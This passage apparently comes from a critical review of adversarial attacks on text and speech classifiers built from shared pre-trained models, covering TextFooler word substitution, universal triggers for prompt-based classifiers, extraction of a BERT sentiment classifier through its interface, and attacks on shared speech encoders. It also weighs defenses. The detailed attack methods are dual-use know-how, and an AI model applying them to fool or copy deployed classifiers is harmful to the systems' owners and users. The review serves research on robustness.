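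Pal and Tople describe their altered texts as indistinguishable to humans but report no test with readers. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, had people judge word replacements made by four other attack methods. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analyzed did not preserve the meaning. If the IMDB attack is similar, many of its successes changed the meaning of the review.

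### Whether transfer learning causes the weakness

Pal and Tople conclude that building on a public model makes a classifier easier to attack. But on the fake-news task, their attack worked better when the classifier's vectors were fine-tuned than when they were frozen. With 20 neighbors and a 20% word limit, it made 89.3% of real articles look fake with fine-tuned vectors and 75.3% with frozen ones. For fake articles made to look real, the rates were 70.5% and 54.1%. This happened even though the attack's shadow model was much worse at predicting the fine-tuned classifier's word scores. If the attack worked because the attacker knew the public vectors, the frozen classifier should have been easier to fool, since the attacker knows its first layer exactly.

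There are two likely reasons. A thousand common words make up most of any text, and the attacker has queried those directly, so errors in the shadow model's guesses about rarer words may matter little. The fine-tuned classifier also seems to depend more on individual words than the frozen one does. The two were about equally accurate, but adding up word scores predicted the correct labels much better for the fine-tuned classifier. Pal and Tople write that their adversarial examples "do not rely on GloVe vectors" but on the classifier's use of certain words as important features. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer learning is to blame.

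A suitable control would be the same recurrent network, trained from random word vectors and attacked in the same way. Pal and Tople trained shadow models on scores from a randomly initialized classifier, but they report no attack on such a classifier. They instead compare their average success rate on IMDB (96.7% with dropout) to rates from other papers, whose classifiers they describe as not transfer-learned. The best of the earlier attacks, by Alzantot and colleagues, reached 97% against a recurrent network, though with unlimited queries. The other four ranged from 67.45% to 93.92%, but they used different methods, and three of them targeted convolutional networks. The comparison therefore does not show that a classifier built on GloVe is more vulnerable than one trained from scratch.

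The savings in queries and time are better supported. The attack took 7 seconds per altered review, compared with 43 seconds for the method of Alzantot and colleagues. But the attack was less reliable when the classifier had more classes. When Pal and Tople tried to get political newsgroup posts classified as other subjects, the average success rate was 75% with six classes and 41% with 20, even though they allowed hundreds of candidate neighbors for each word.

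They argue that adversarial training, which adds altered texts with their correct labels to the training data, would also fail because the attack could switch to other words. They did not test this, but they cite as evidence a similar attack by Alzantot and colleagues that still worked after such training.

### Shortening and padding news articles

The word-score attack did not work well on a classifier built from BERT, which Pal and Tople attribute to BERT's use of context. They therefore tried two other attacks on BERT, both on fake news rather than sentiment.

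The simpler attack deletes sentences. In the training data, 72% of real articles but only 45% of fake ones reached BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens. When Pal and Tople shortened 100 real articles, the classifier's accuracy on them fell from around 90% to 12%. They report that 78% of real news was misclassified, but that figure appears to be the difference between the two accuracies. Accuracy on shortened fake articles rose to 100%.

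Any classifier trained on those articles could have learned that short articles tend to be fake, whatever model it started from. Pal and Tople say that BERT's features capture the length of a text, which may be true, but they didn't test the GloVe classifier, or one trained from scratch, on shortened articles. An attacker also doesn't need a copy of BERT to delete sentences. This result is better evidence of a bias in the dataset than of a weakness that came from the pre-trained model.

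Pal and Tople's other attack does use BERT's features, much like the attack by Wang and colleagues that matched one picture's features to another's. They took a real article that the classifier labeled confidently and computed its features with the public BERT. They then added sentences from the real article, one at a time, to 100 fake articles, which brought the fake articles' features closer to the real one's. The classifier's accuracy on the fake articles fell from 100% to 61%.

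This could be same-checkpoint transfer, but the added sentences also made the articles longer. Each fake article originally had fewer than 200 tokens, and the same classifier is more likely to label longer articles real. Padding the articles with sentences from another fake article would have separated the two effects. The altered articles also contained a fair amount of real news, so labeling them "real" was less clearly wrong.

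The conditions also favored the attacker. Pal and Tople fine-tuned BERT at a learning rate of 0.000001, which they expected to leave its features almost unchanged. They acknowledge that stronger fine-tuning would make the attack harder, but when they raised the rate 1,000-fold, to 0.001, accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 92% to 70%. They report no results for rates in between.

### Triggers found on the language model alone

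Some attacks on text need no queries to the classifier. They work best on prompt-based classifiers, which keep the layer that models like BERT use during pre-training to fill in hidden words. To classify a review, the builder adds a phrase such as "It was ___." and lets the model fill the blank, with "good" meaning positive and "bad" meaning negative. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole model, often with only a few labeled examples. This setup helps the attacker because the layer that turns features into an answer is also public, at least in the form it had before fine-tuning.

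Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, used this to find triggers, short strings of tokens that disrupt the model's answer when inserted into almost any text. They took ordinary Wikipedia text, hid a word y and inserted a trigger t near the gap. They then searched for the trigger that minimizes

L(t) = average of log P(y | text, t),

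where P is the probability that the public model gives to the correct word. To improve a trigger, the search program estimates the effect of swapping one token for another. If e and e′ are the vectors of the old and new tokens and g is the gradient of L at e, the swap changes L by roughly (e′ − e)·g. The program shortlists the swaps with the most negative estimates, tests them in full and keeps the five best triggers for the next round. It uses 512 pieces of text for each trigger and no labeled reviews.

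The resulting triggers look like stray text from web pages, for example "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues suspect that the language model learned spurious associations from badly cleaned web pages in its training data.

They tested the triggers on classifiers built from RoBERTa-large. The sentiment classifiers were trained on only 16 labeled examples per class. The attacker could try three triggers on each review and succeeded if any of them changed a correct answer. The table gives their results on SST, a set of film-review sentences, and on IMDB. All the triggers in it are five tokens long and were found on RoBERTa-large. The prompt-based rows use triggers designed for a particular position in the text.

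| Classifier | IMDB: triggers | IMDB: random words | SST: triggers | SST: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based, RoBERTa-large | 43.7% | 8.1% | 62.6% | 33.0% |
| Conventional, RoBERTa-large | 10.5% | 8.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Prompt-based, BERT-large | 18.6% | not reported | 49.4% | not reported |

Over six tasks, the triggers fooled prompt-based RoBERTa classifiers 49.9% of the time on average, while random words fooled them about 18% of the time. The comparison matters most on SST, where five random words fooled the classifier in a third of cases. The results also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and the triggers worked less well as the builder used more training examples.

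To attack conventional classifiers, Xu and colleagues searched for triggers that moved the classification token's features as far as possible in the public model. With five tokens, these triggers were barely better than random words, and with three they were slightly worse on both sentiment tasks. They found that fine-tuning had changed the token's features drastically, while the trigger hardly moved them.

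The fine-tuning explanation is plausible, but the attack was also weak because it maximized the size of the shift without controlling its direction. The experiment also did not test whether an attacker could train a conventional sentiment classifier from the same checkpoint and search for triggers on that. Although this simple attack failed on conventional classifiers, they may still be vulnerable to other attacks that use the public model.

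Xu and colleagues also tried the RoBERTa triggers on prompt-based classifiers built from BERT-large. The attacks' success rate averaged about 41% over the six tasks, not far below the 49.9% on RoBERTa, although on IMDB it fell by more than half. Much of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require the classifier to share weights with the model the triggers were made on. It may not require leftover web-page text in the training data either, since BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia. Without a random-word test on BERT, though, we can't tell how much of the 41% comes from the design of the triggers.

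Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that adversarial prompts made on a base large language model worked better against models fine-tuned from it than prompts made on unrelated models did.

### More natural triggers, and filters against them

A person would notice "Email Cancel Send" in the middle of a film review, and a program might be able to detect it too. Xu and colleagues tested a filter that uses another language model, GPT-2, to delete any word if the rest of the text is more predictable without it. On SST, the filter cut the success rate of the five-token triggers from 62.6% to 14.4% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

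Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, tried to make triggers harder to filter. They added a second term to the objective, which rewards triggers whose tokens are likely to follow one another:

minimize L_adv(t) + α L_sem(t).

L_adv is low when the model fails to predict the hidden word, L_sem is low when each token of the trigger is probable given the ones before it, and α sets the balance between the two. One resulting trigger is "Related Articles Sega Console Controller". It reads more like a phrase than the earlier ones but still has nothing to do with a film review. Xu and Wang acknowledge that human judges found their triggers not natural enough.

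With a suitable α, the new triggers came close to 100% success on both sentiment tasks for classifiers built from RoBERTa-large. But the best α differed between tasks, and an attacker with no access to the private classifier can't test which value works best. Against classifiers built from BERT-large, five-token triggers made on RoBERTa succeeded on SST between 37.33% and 60.10% of the time, depending on α, compared with 36.23% for triggers made without the new term.

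Xu and Wang also reran the 2022 method and got some very different figures. For five-token triggers transferred from RoBERTa to BERT on IMDB, they report 47.53%, while the two versions in the 2022 paper reached 14.2% and 18.6%. Some variation is expected, because the classifiers were trained on few examples and the papers used different triggers and allowed different numbers of them per text. But a gap this large makes any single figure from either paper weak evidence.

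The filter results are also inconsistent. When Xu and Wang used a similar filter on SST, the 2022 triggers still succeeded 41.57% of the time, compared with 14.4% in the earlier test. Their filter also lowered ordinary accuracy by almost ten percentage points. It even raised the success rate of some of the new triggers, perhaps because it removed words the classifier needed.

Xu and Wang also inserted their triggers into reviews given to GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that they could reach only through an interface. The triggers changed 23.82% of its correct answers on SST and 51.04% on IMDB. They give no random-word result for this model. They also counted an answer as correct only if the right label appeared in its first five tokens, so a reply that gave the right label later could count as a successful attack.

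In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) continue the search for natural triggers by combining a filter on parts of speech with a penalty for improbable wording. On SST, their triggers lowered a sentiment model's accuracy to 4% when turning positive predictions negative and to 12% when turning negative predictions positive. Training on the triggers raised the 12% to 48%, which is still slightly worse than guessing between two labels. Each trigger pushes towards one sentiment label, so the search presumably requires knowledge of the task, which the attackers in the 2022 and 2024 papers did not have.

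### Susceptibility from earlier training

A classifier's training history can also make it easy to attack, even if no adversarial example transfers to it. Direct attacks on finished classifiers often succeed anyway. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) reports success rates between 30% and 78% for widely used public models. So to measure the effect of earlier training, an experimenter has to attack models with different histories in the same way and compare the results.

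Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, did this with three datasets of biased and unbiased text, one each for gender bias, political bias and hate speech. They fine-tuned some models directly on 600 examples from one dataset. They trained others first on 12,000 examples from a different dataset, then on the same 600. They then generated new adversarial examples against each finished model with TextFooler and with A2T, a word-replacement method that uses the model's gradients. The table shows the attacks' average success rate without and with the earlier training, and in how many of the 12 individual comparisons the rate increased.

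| Model | Gender bias | Political bias | Hate speech | Increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.6% → 55.8% | 47.0% → 51.6% | 49.0% → 51.5% | 11 of 12 |
| BERT-large | 48.5% → 51.3% | 50.0% → 49.5% | 49.1% → 51.6% | 9 of 12 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% → 55.7% | 34.8% → 44.5% | 43.1% → 46.9% | 12 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 50.3% → 46.3% | 35.5% → 47.4% | 36.0% → 40.3% | 8 of 12 |

Earlier training usually made the models easier to attack, though the effect was smaller on average in the larger versions. Accuracy on unaltered text often rose too, so a builder who checks only accuracy would miss the change. The increases are mostly modest, and the table of averages has no margins of error.

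It's less clear that the models inherited anything specific from the other dataset. Those with earlier training had seen 21 times as many labeled examples in total, and the extra training alone may have changed how they respond to word replacements. Adding 12,000 examples from the target dataset instead would have tested this possibility. Turbal and colleagues suggest that models may forget useful knowledge or learn misleading shortcuts, but don't settle on a cause. They also didn't test the finished models on adversarial examples made at the first stage, so the experiment doesn't measure a transfer rate.

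Adding adversarial examples to the training data only partly helped. In one experiment, Turbal and colleagues trained BERT on hate speech, political bias and gender bias in turn, with adversarial examples making up 10% of the data. Compared with training without them, this lowered the A2T attack's final success rate on gender bias from 33.1% to 26.43%, but raised it on hate speech, the first dataset, from 21.55% to 25.3%.

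## Text: transfer between separately trained sentiment classifiers

An attacker can also train their own sentiment classifier, alter reviews until it mislabels them, and send the altered reviews to a private classifier. The attacker knows all the weights of their own classifier and can query it as often as they like, but may not know how similar it is to the private one.

### Altering one film review

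TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only the label probabilities of the classifier it is run on. Take an invented review, "The film is slow and tedious, and its ending is clumsy", which a classifier labels negative with 96% probability. The program first deletes each word in turn and gives it the importance score

I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w),

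where F is the probability of the original label. Suppose the probability falls to 71% without "tedious" and to 80% without "clumsy", but hardly changes without "film". The scores for the first two are then 0.25 and 0.16, so the program starts with "tedious". It never replaces very common words such as "the". If deleting a word flips the label outright, the formula also adds the rise in the other label's probability, which doubles the score when there are only two labels.

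The program then collects up to 50 substitutes for "tedious" from a table of word vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms close together. It drops words that are too far from "tedious" or are a different part of speech, such as "tedium". To check that the meaning stays similar, it puts each remaining word into the review and uses a separate network to turn the old and new versions into vectors. It keeps only the substitutes for which the two vectors are similar enough.

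Suppose "boring" leaves the negative probability at 95% and "lengthy" lowers it to 64%. Neither flips the label, so the program keeps "lengthy" and moves on to "clumsy". Replacing "clumsy" with "awkward" gives 55%, and replacing it with "ungainly" gives 43%, which makes the label positive, so the program stops. If several substitutes had flipped the label, it would have kept the one with the highest similarity score. The review now reads "The film is slow and lengthy, and its ending is ungainly". Most readers would still call that negative, though it is milder than the original.

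Jin and colleagues write that the meaning check compares the altered text to the original, but their pseudocode compares each new version to the one before it. A program that follows the pseudocode could accept several small changes of meaning that add up to a large one.

TextFooler is very effective against the classifier it is run on. When Jin and colleagues ran it on a BERT model that classifies single sentences from film reviews, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with about one word in six replaced. On full-length IMDB reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words replaced, but each review took 1,134 queries on average. The owner of a private classifier could notice that many queries or charge for them. This is one reason to make the queries on a substitute model and send only the finished text to the real target.

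*BERT-ATTACK* (2020) replaces words in a sentence with words that BERT predicts for the same positions. These substitutes fit the context better than words from a fixed table, but they can still mean something different from the originals. On Yelp business reviews, the attack lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words. TextFooler had lowered accuracy to 6.6% by changing 13.9%.

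### How often the altered reviews fool a second classifier

These attacks succeed much less often on a classifier they were not run on. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler's examples transfer moderately. *BERT-ATTACK* reports that its examples transfer less well in text classification than in natural language inference, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

*Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) measures transfer between two sentiment classifiers, BERT and a BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions). It compares two ways of searching for a combination of word replacements that fools a classifier: particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far, and a local search. The table shows the share of texts altered to fool one classifier that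 the other got wrong.

| Source → target | Reviews | Particle swarm | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM → BERT | IMDB | 19.3% | 22.5% |
| BiLSTM → BERT | SST | 30.5% | 35.7% |
| BERT → BiLSTM | IMDB | 17.2% | 20.6% |
| BERT → BiLSTM | SST | 36.6% | 40.9% |

The IMDB rates are low, and ordinary classification errors may account for a good part of them. Jin and colleagues' recurrent network mislabeled about 10% of unaltered IMDB reviews, and a BiLSTM trained on the same data probably has a similar error rate. Transfer was more common on SST, whose texts are single sentences. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so a second classifier can still classify the review correctly after the attack has changed a few words, while the sentiment of a single sentence may depend on one or two words.

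A different attack transferred better on Yelp. In *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), a recurrent network misclassified 47.5% of the Yelp examples made on BERT. In the same paper's test on natural language inference, a recurrent model called ESIM misclassified 34.9% of the examples made on BERT. The attack's effect on the two tasks probably differed by more than these rates do. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, a similar recurrent network misclassified only 3.4% of unaltered Yelp reviews, while ESIM misclassified about 23% of unaltered inference examples. If the models in the 2022 paper were about as accurate, the attack added about 44 percentage points of error on Yelp and 12 on inference.

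That contradicts *BERT-ATTACK*, which found that transfer is stronger in natural language inference. Some of the disagreement may come from counting every error as a transfer, since models make more errors on inference even on unaltered text.

A likely reason for weak transfer is that TextFooler stops at the first replacement that flips the source classifier's label. This leaves the review only just past that classifier's decision boundary, as in the smallest-change image attack that Wang and colleagues tried. An attacker who wants transfer could keep replacing words after the label flips, but this would alter the review more heavily.

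The ranking of words by importance is also specific to the source model. *TF-Attack* (2024), which deals with large language models, reports that importance scores differ markedly between victim models and that this limits transfer. If "tedious" matters most to one classifier and "clumsy" to another, replacements chosen for the first will be less effective against the second. *TF-Attack* therefore has a separate language model pick the important words. A ranking based on how a general reader would understand the review should suit more classifiers.

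### A comparison of 63 classifiers

Most attack papers test transfer on two or three models as a side experiment. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made it the main subject of *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*. They trained 63 models to classify film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. With each of two attacks, they collected 500 examples that fooled a given source model and tested them on the other models. They report fooling rates, the percentage of those examples that also fooled another model. With 500 examples, a 20% rate for a single pair of models has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, which is small enough to compare pairs.

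The aim was to find out which differences between two models reduce transfer. This required a base rate, because adversarial examples don't always transfer even between two models of the same kind. For example, if 45% of examples transfer between two recurrent networks with identical settings, and 30% transfer when the second network reads letters instead of words, then the change in how the text is split reduced transfer by 15 percentage points from the base rate. Comparing the 30% with 100% would wrongly attribute a drop of 70 points to that change.

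Tokenization, the way a model splits text into units, mattered most for transfer, followed by network architecture, the type of word embedding (the vectors a model starts from), and model capacity. The importance of tokenization makes sense for attacks that replace words. A model that reads whole words has a fixed vocabulary and treats any word outside it as unknown, so swapping in a rare synonym may erase the information in the original word. BERT splits the same synonym into pieces that are in its vocabulary and may still recognize it. A replacement that fools the whole-word model in this way can therefore fail to fool BERT.

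These averages are for the news articles:

| Source → target | Examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| LSTM → BERT family | 19.0% |
| BERT family → LSTM | 35.7% |
| BERT family → BERT family | 39.6% |

An LSTM is a recurrent network, usually much smaller than BERT. Examples made on BERT-like models fooled LSTMs only about four percentage points less often than they fooled other BERT-like models. Examples made on LSTMs fooled BERT much less often.

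BERT's greater resistance to direct attacks may explain the difference. TextFooler had to replace 22.0% of the words to fool a BERT news classifier, compared with 18.6% for an LSTM, and still succeeded less often against BERT. Changes large enough to fool BERT may be more than enough to fool the LSTM. But in the IMDB figures above, transfer from BERT to the BiLSTM was slightly less common than transfer in the other direction. On SST, transfer from BERT was more common than transfer to it, as in the news data, but by only five or six percentage points. The large gap may therefore be specific to news topics or to the attacks Yuan and colleagues used.

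Yuan and colleagues also built examples that transfer much more widely by attacking an ensemble, a set of source models that each example must fool together. A replacement that works only because of one model's vocabulary or random starting weights will fail against the other models, so the search will discard it. They chose the models with a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets, keeps the best, and recombines and alters them over several rounds. They report that examples made on the resulting ensemble fool almost all existing models.

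They attribute this to weaknesses in how models learn and to biases in the training data, such as a word that occurs mostly in positive reviews. They also derived general word-replacement rules from the adversarial examples and suggest using these rules to diagnose models. Anyone who has such a rule can apply it without a source model. Keeping a classifier's design secret gives little protection if the weakness comes from a widely used dataset, though a classifier trained on private reviews may not have that weakness.

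### Classifiers built from the same copy of BERT

The average for the BERT family doesn't show what happens when two classifiers start from the same checkpoint. *EFSG* (2020) comes closer. It fine-tuned one BERT model several times with the same training data and settings, so the classifiers differed only because of randomness in fine-tuning. It did this for two tasks, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. It then used an evolutionary search to generate sentences that fooled one classifier and tested them on four others.

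The four classifiers got about 99% of the generated sentences wrong in the grammar task and 97% in the paraphrase task. The paper also reports that about 40% and 60% of the sentences, respectively, "fooled" the other models, which presumably refers only to errors made with high confidence.

These very high rates may not apply to altered reviews. A search that can generate any sentence can move far from ordinary English, to inputs on which no fine-tuning data corrected the model, while an attack on a review has to stay close to a real text. The four classifiers also shared their fine-tuning data, so the result doesn't separate the influence of the checkpoint from that of the data. *EFSG* concludes that the weaknesses are independent of the fine-tuning process, which is too strong, since the experiment changed only the random part of that process.

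### Copying a sentiment classifier through its interface

An attacker who has BERT but no labeled reviews can get labels from the private classifier. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* The attacker sends the private classifier a large number of texts, records the probabilities it returns and fine-tunes a public BERT to reproduce them. This gives the attacker a working copy whose weights they know. In the main experiments, the private classifier and the copy both started from BERT, so the experiments test transfer between two classifiers fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

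The copies were accurate even though the attacker didn't have the original training data. He and colleagues queried the Yelp classifier with as many Amazon reviews as there were reviews in its training set. The copy classified 94.1% of the Yelp test reviews correctly, compared with 95.6% for the original. When they used news articles as queries, the copy reached 91.1%. They estimated that the 520,000 queries for Yelp would cost $520 at Google's prices. With a tenth as many queries, the copy was 92.4% accurate.

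To alter the reviews, they put typing errors, such as swapped, inserted or deleted letters or "agg" for "egg", into the words that most affected the copy's output. They used the copy's gradients to find these words. They compared this attack with three others that use only the copy's outputs. The table shows what share of each attack's altered reviews fooled the private classifiers. Trustpilot is a site with reviews of companies.

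| Attack run on the copy | Trustpilot | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors chosen with gradients | 48.6% | 35.5% |
| TextFooler | 27.5% | 17.3% |
| TextBugger | 21.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepWordBug | 18.4% | 18.5% |

He et al. define transferability as the private classifier's error rate on altered texts. On Trustpilot, the classifier mislabeled 14.5% of ordinary reviews, so DeepWordBug's 18.4% may be barely above the error rate without an attack. Trustpilot reviews also use a five-point scale. If the classifier predicts all five scores, confusing four stars with five would count as a successful transfer.

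The gradient-based attack did clearly better, which He and colleagues take as evidence that the copy makes the private classifier more vulnerable. The results in the table don't establish this, because the methods also alter the text differently. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms and checks that the meaning is preserved, while the best attack misspells words. He and colleagues could have measured what the copying added by running the same misspelling attack on a BERT fine-tuned on other labeled reviews, without querying the private classifier. They also report no test with misspellings in randomly chosen words.

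Better copies, made with five times as many queries, didn't always raise the success rate. It rose from 35.5% to 43.3% on Yelp but fell slightly on Trustpilot, from 48.6% to 47.3%.

He and colleagues tested copies built from the wrong checkpoint only on news topics. With a copy based on the smaller BERT, they got these results:

| Private news classifier built from | Altered texts that fooled it |
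|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47.5% |
| BERT-large | 42.7% |
| RoBERTa-base | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | 27.7% |

XLNet is another pre-trained language model, about as old as RoBERTa. The copies were almost equally accurate in all six cases, so differences in copy accuracy explain little of the results. But RoBERTa and XLNet may just resist misspellings better than BERT does. He and colleagues didn't build copies from RoBERTa or XLNet, so their results don't show whether a RoBERTa classifier is easier to fool with examples made on a copy built from RoBERTa.

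A private sentiment classifier built from BERT-base misclassified 47.5% of the adversarial texts made on a BERT-base copy and 37.2% of those made on a BERT-large copy. A private classifier built from BERT-large misclassified 59.3% of the texts made on the BERT-large copy and 42.7% of those made on the BERT-base copy. Each private classifier was easier to fool with texts made on a copy built from the same checkpoint. One classifier being easier to fool overall would not explain both results, and neither would one copy producing more effective texts overall.

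Using the same checkpoint as the target raised the attacker's success rate by about 13 percentage points, averaged over the two sizes. This is probably the cleanest evidence that a shared checkpoint helps an attacker on text, although the matched models also had the same number of layers and He and colleagues report only one figure for each pair. Guessing the wrong checkpoint reduced success only modestly, and even the worst mismatch in the table left the attacker with more than half the success rate of the matched pair.

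### Limiting what the interface returns

He et al. conclude that the owner of a classifier can't stop these attacks without making it less accurate, but their own results on Yelp are somewhat more encouraging. When the interface gave customers only the label, without probabilities, the success rate of the transferred examples fell from 35.5% to 21.6%, and the classifier's accuracy stayed at 95.6%.

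The same change helped less on Trustpilot, where the rate fell from 48.6% to 40.2%. Adding a little random noise to the probabilities lowered the rate on Yelp but raised it to 55.0% on Trustpilot. It's hard to see why noise would help an attacker, so differences of several percentage points in this study may be due to chance.

Heavy noise worked best, lowering the attack's success rate on Trustpilot to 28.3%, but it also reduced the service's accuracy on ordinary reviews from 85.5% to 63.2%. An attacker's copy was far more accurate than the noisy service, at 82.7%, presumably because training on many noisy answers averages out the noise.

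A classifier with 63.2% accuracy gets 36.8% of ordinary reviews wrong, more than the 28.3% reported for altered ones. This may be because He and colleagues left out reviews that the classifier already mislabeled, or turned off the noise for the transfer test. If they left out those mislabeled reviews throughout, DeepWordBug's low score is no longer a concern.

### Whether an altered review keeps its sentiment

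All of these rates depend on the assumption that an altered review keeps its correct label. Critics of word replacement argue that the correct label often changes. The strongest evidence for their view is Hauser and colleagues' finding that almost none of the attacks they analyzed preserved the meaning.

Jin and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about TextFooler. They report that people still classified its altered texts correctly and found them similar in meaning to the originals and acceptable in grammar. They took 100 film-review sentences that the program had altered to fool a recurrent network and mixed them with the unaltered versions. Two native English speakers rated the grammar of each text, labeled its sentiment and judged whether the altered version was similar to the original.

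The test was small and covered the easier case. Fooling BERT on the same kind of sentence required replacing 16.7% of the words instead of 14.9%, which gives more chances to change the sentiment. The judges also didn't see any full-length reviews.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because keeping the meaning is a stricter requirement than keeping the label. "Unspeakable assassination" is a nonsensical replacement for "terrible plot", but the review is still negative, so a classifier that calls it positive has made a real error. Hauser and colleagues' result matters to anyone who needs altered reviews to pass as natural writing, but measuring classification errors requires only that the label still be correct.

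*Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) offers indirect evidence that some examples are invalid even by the weaker standard. It retrained a BiLSTM on film reviews after adding 692 adversarial examples, equal to about 10% of the original training set. The retrained classifier resisted attacks better when people had selected 692 valid examples by hand than when the examples were unselected. If nearly all the generated examples had been valid, the selection should have made little difference.

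Transfer tests also help check whether the replacements really reversed the sentiment. If most of them had, a good second classifier would usually have given the new label. In the IMDB experiment above, BERT kept the original label for 77% to 81% of the reviews altered to fool the BiLSTM, so it seems unlikely that most of those reviews had changed sentiment. On SST, BERT kept only 64% to 69% of the labels, so more of these short texts may really have changed sentiment. The check is rough because a classifier can miss a real change or give the new label when the sentiment hasn't changed.

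High transfer rates on text are harder to interpret for the same reason. A replacement that turns a negative review positive will count as fooling every accurate classifier, whatever its design or checkpoint. An ensemble attack keeps the replacements that work on many models at once, and these will include the ones that changed the sentiment. Human labels for the altered texts are therefore more important for checking Yuan and colleagues' claim to fool almost all models than for checking a claim of 20% transfer.

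Misspellings largely avoid this problem. A reader who sees "terible acting" still knows what the reviewer thought, so He and colleagues' rates are less likely to count correct classifications as errors. However, the owner of a classifier could run a spelling checker on incoming reviews, which wouldn't stop a well-chosen synonym.

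## Speech: attacking a shared encoder without knowing the task

An attacker can change every number in a recording by a tiny amount, and so can disturb a speech encoder's features directly, as in the attacks on images. If many tasks use the same encoder, this method might damage all of them. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) made the first attempt to test this in *Characterizing the Adversarial Vulnerability of Speech Self-Supervised Learning*, using the SUPERB benchmark, in which every task uses the same frozen encoder.

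The SUPERB tasks cover what someone said, who said it, what they want and how they feel. The heads depend heavily on the encoder. Yang and colleagues found that a linear head recognized the intent of 92.35% of spoken commands using features from the smaller wav2vec 2.0, but only 9.10% using an ordinary table of sound frequencies.

### One attack for nine tasks

Wu and colleagues attacked nine of the ten tasks, leaving out the search for a spoken phrase in a set of recordings. They considered two attackers, neither of whom knows the task or the head. One has the exact encoder inside the private system, while the other has only HuBERT when the system uses wav2vec 2.0, or the reverse.

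The attacker can't see how each head weights the encoder's layers either, so the attack uses a plain average of all the layers' outputs, z, and tries to move it as far as possible:

xₙ₊₁ = clip(xₙ + α · sign(∇‖z(x) − z(xₙ)‖)).

This is projected gradient descent again, now used to increase the distance between the original and the altered features. Each step moves every number in the recording by the same amount α, and the clip function enforces the limit ε. The rule as written can't move away from the unaltered recording, because the distance there is zero and its gradient gives no direction. The program presumably starts from a slightly altered copy.

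For each task, Wu and colleagues attacked 100 recordings, repeated the experiment three times and averaged the results. As a control, they added Gaussian noise (random noise with a bell-shaped distribution) of the same strength. The table gives five of the nine tasks. "Same" means the attacker had the system's own encoder, and "other" means the attacker had the other one.

| Measure | wav2vec 2.0: same | wav2vec 2.0: other | wav2vec 2.0: noise | HuBERT: same | HuBERT: other | HuBERT: noise |
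|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 19.20% | 5.54% | 0.48% | 26.76% | 1.94% | 0.05% |
| Keyword accuracy | 65.67% | 91.00% | 98.67% | 64.33% | 96.67% | 99.67% |
| Intent accuracy | 55.67% | 88.33% | 93.67% | 69.67% | 98.33% | 99.67% |
| Speaker accuracy | 81.33% | 87.67% | 97.67% | 76.33% | 93.67% | 98.67% |
| Emotion accuracy | 79.33% | 87.33% | 95.67% | 78.33% | 91.00% | 99.00% |

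When made on the system's own encoder, the attack did far more damage than noise on every task. It still left about four words in five correct on wav2vec 2.0, so a reader could probably follow much of the transcript. It hurt the intent classifier more, lowering its accuracy by 44 percentage points.

Transfer between the two encoders was much weaker. When the attacker used HuBERT against a wav2vec 2.0 system, intent accuracy fell by 11.67 points, but noise alone lowered it by 6.33. In the other direction, the attack lowered intent accuracy only 1.34 points more than noise did, about as much as results varied between repeats. The word error rates are clearer evidence of transfer because noise caused almost no word errors, but the rates under attack were also low.

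Emotion and speaker recognition follow a different pattern. In systems built on wav2vec 2.0, perturbations made on HuBERT caused 61% as much loss in emotion accuracy as perturbations made on wav2vec 2.0 itself, compared with 26% for intent. In systems built on HuBERT, the shares were 42% and 6%. Wu and colleagues don't discuss this difference. It may partly reflect chance, because emotion accuracy varied by several points between repeats, but it appears in both directions. An attacker whose encoder differs from the system's may have a better chance against some tasks than others.

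Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learned from the same recordings if Wu and colleagues used the same size of each, which they don't specify. The smaller versions were both pre-trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, and the larger versions share their training data too. The word error rates also come from audiobooks. Transfer between encoders with different training data could be even weaker.

### Feature shifts and recognition errors

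Wu and colleagues also measured how far the features moved, relative to their original length, in the recognition test on wav2vec 2.0:

| Perturbation | Feature shift | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Made on wav2vec 2.0 | 81.15% | 19.20% |
| Made on HuBERT | 58.09% | 5.54% |
| Gaussian noise | 30.40% | 0.48% |

Larger shifts go with more errors, but the errors grow much faster than the shifts. Noise moved the features by almost a third of their length and changed hardly any words. The HuBERT perturbation shifted the features 72% as far as the direct attack did but caused only 29% as many errors. A shift causes errors only if it moves the features across one of the head's decision boundaries, and the attack controls the size of the shift but not its direction.

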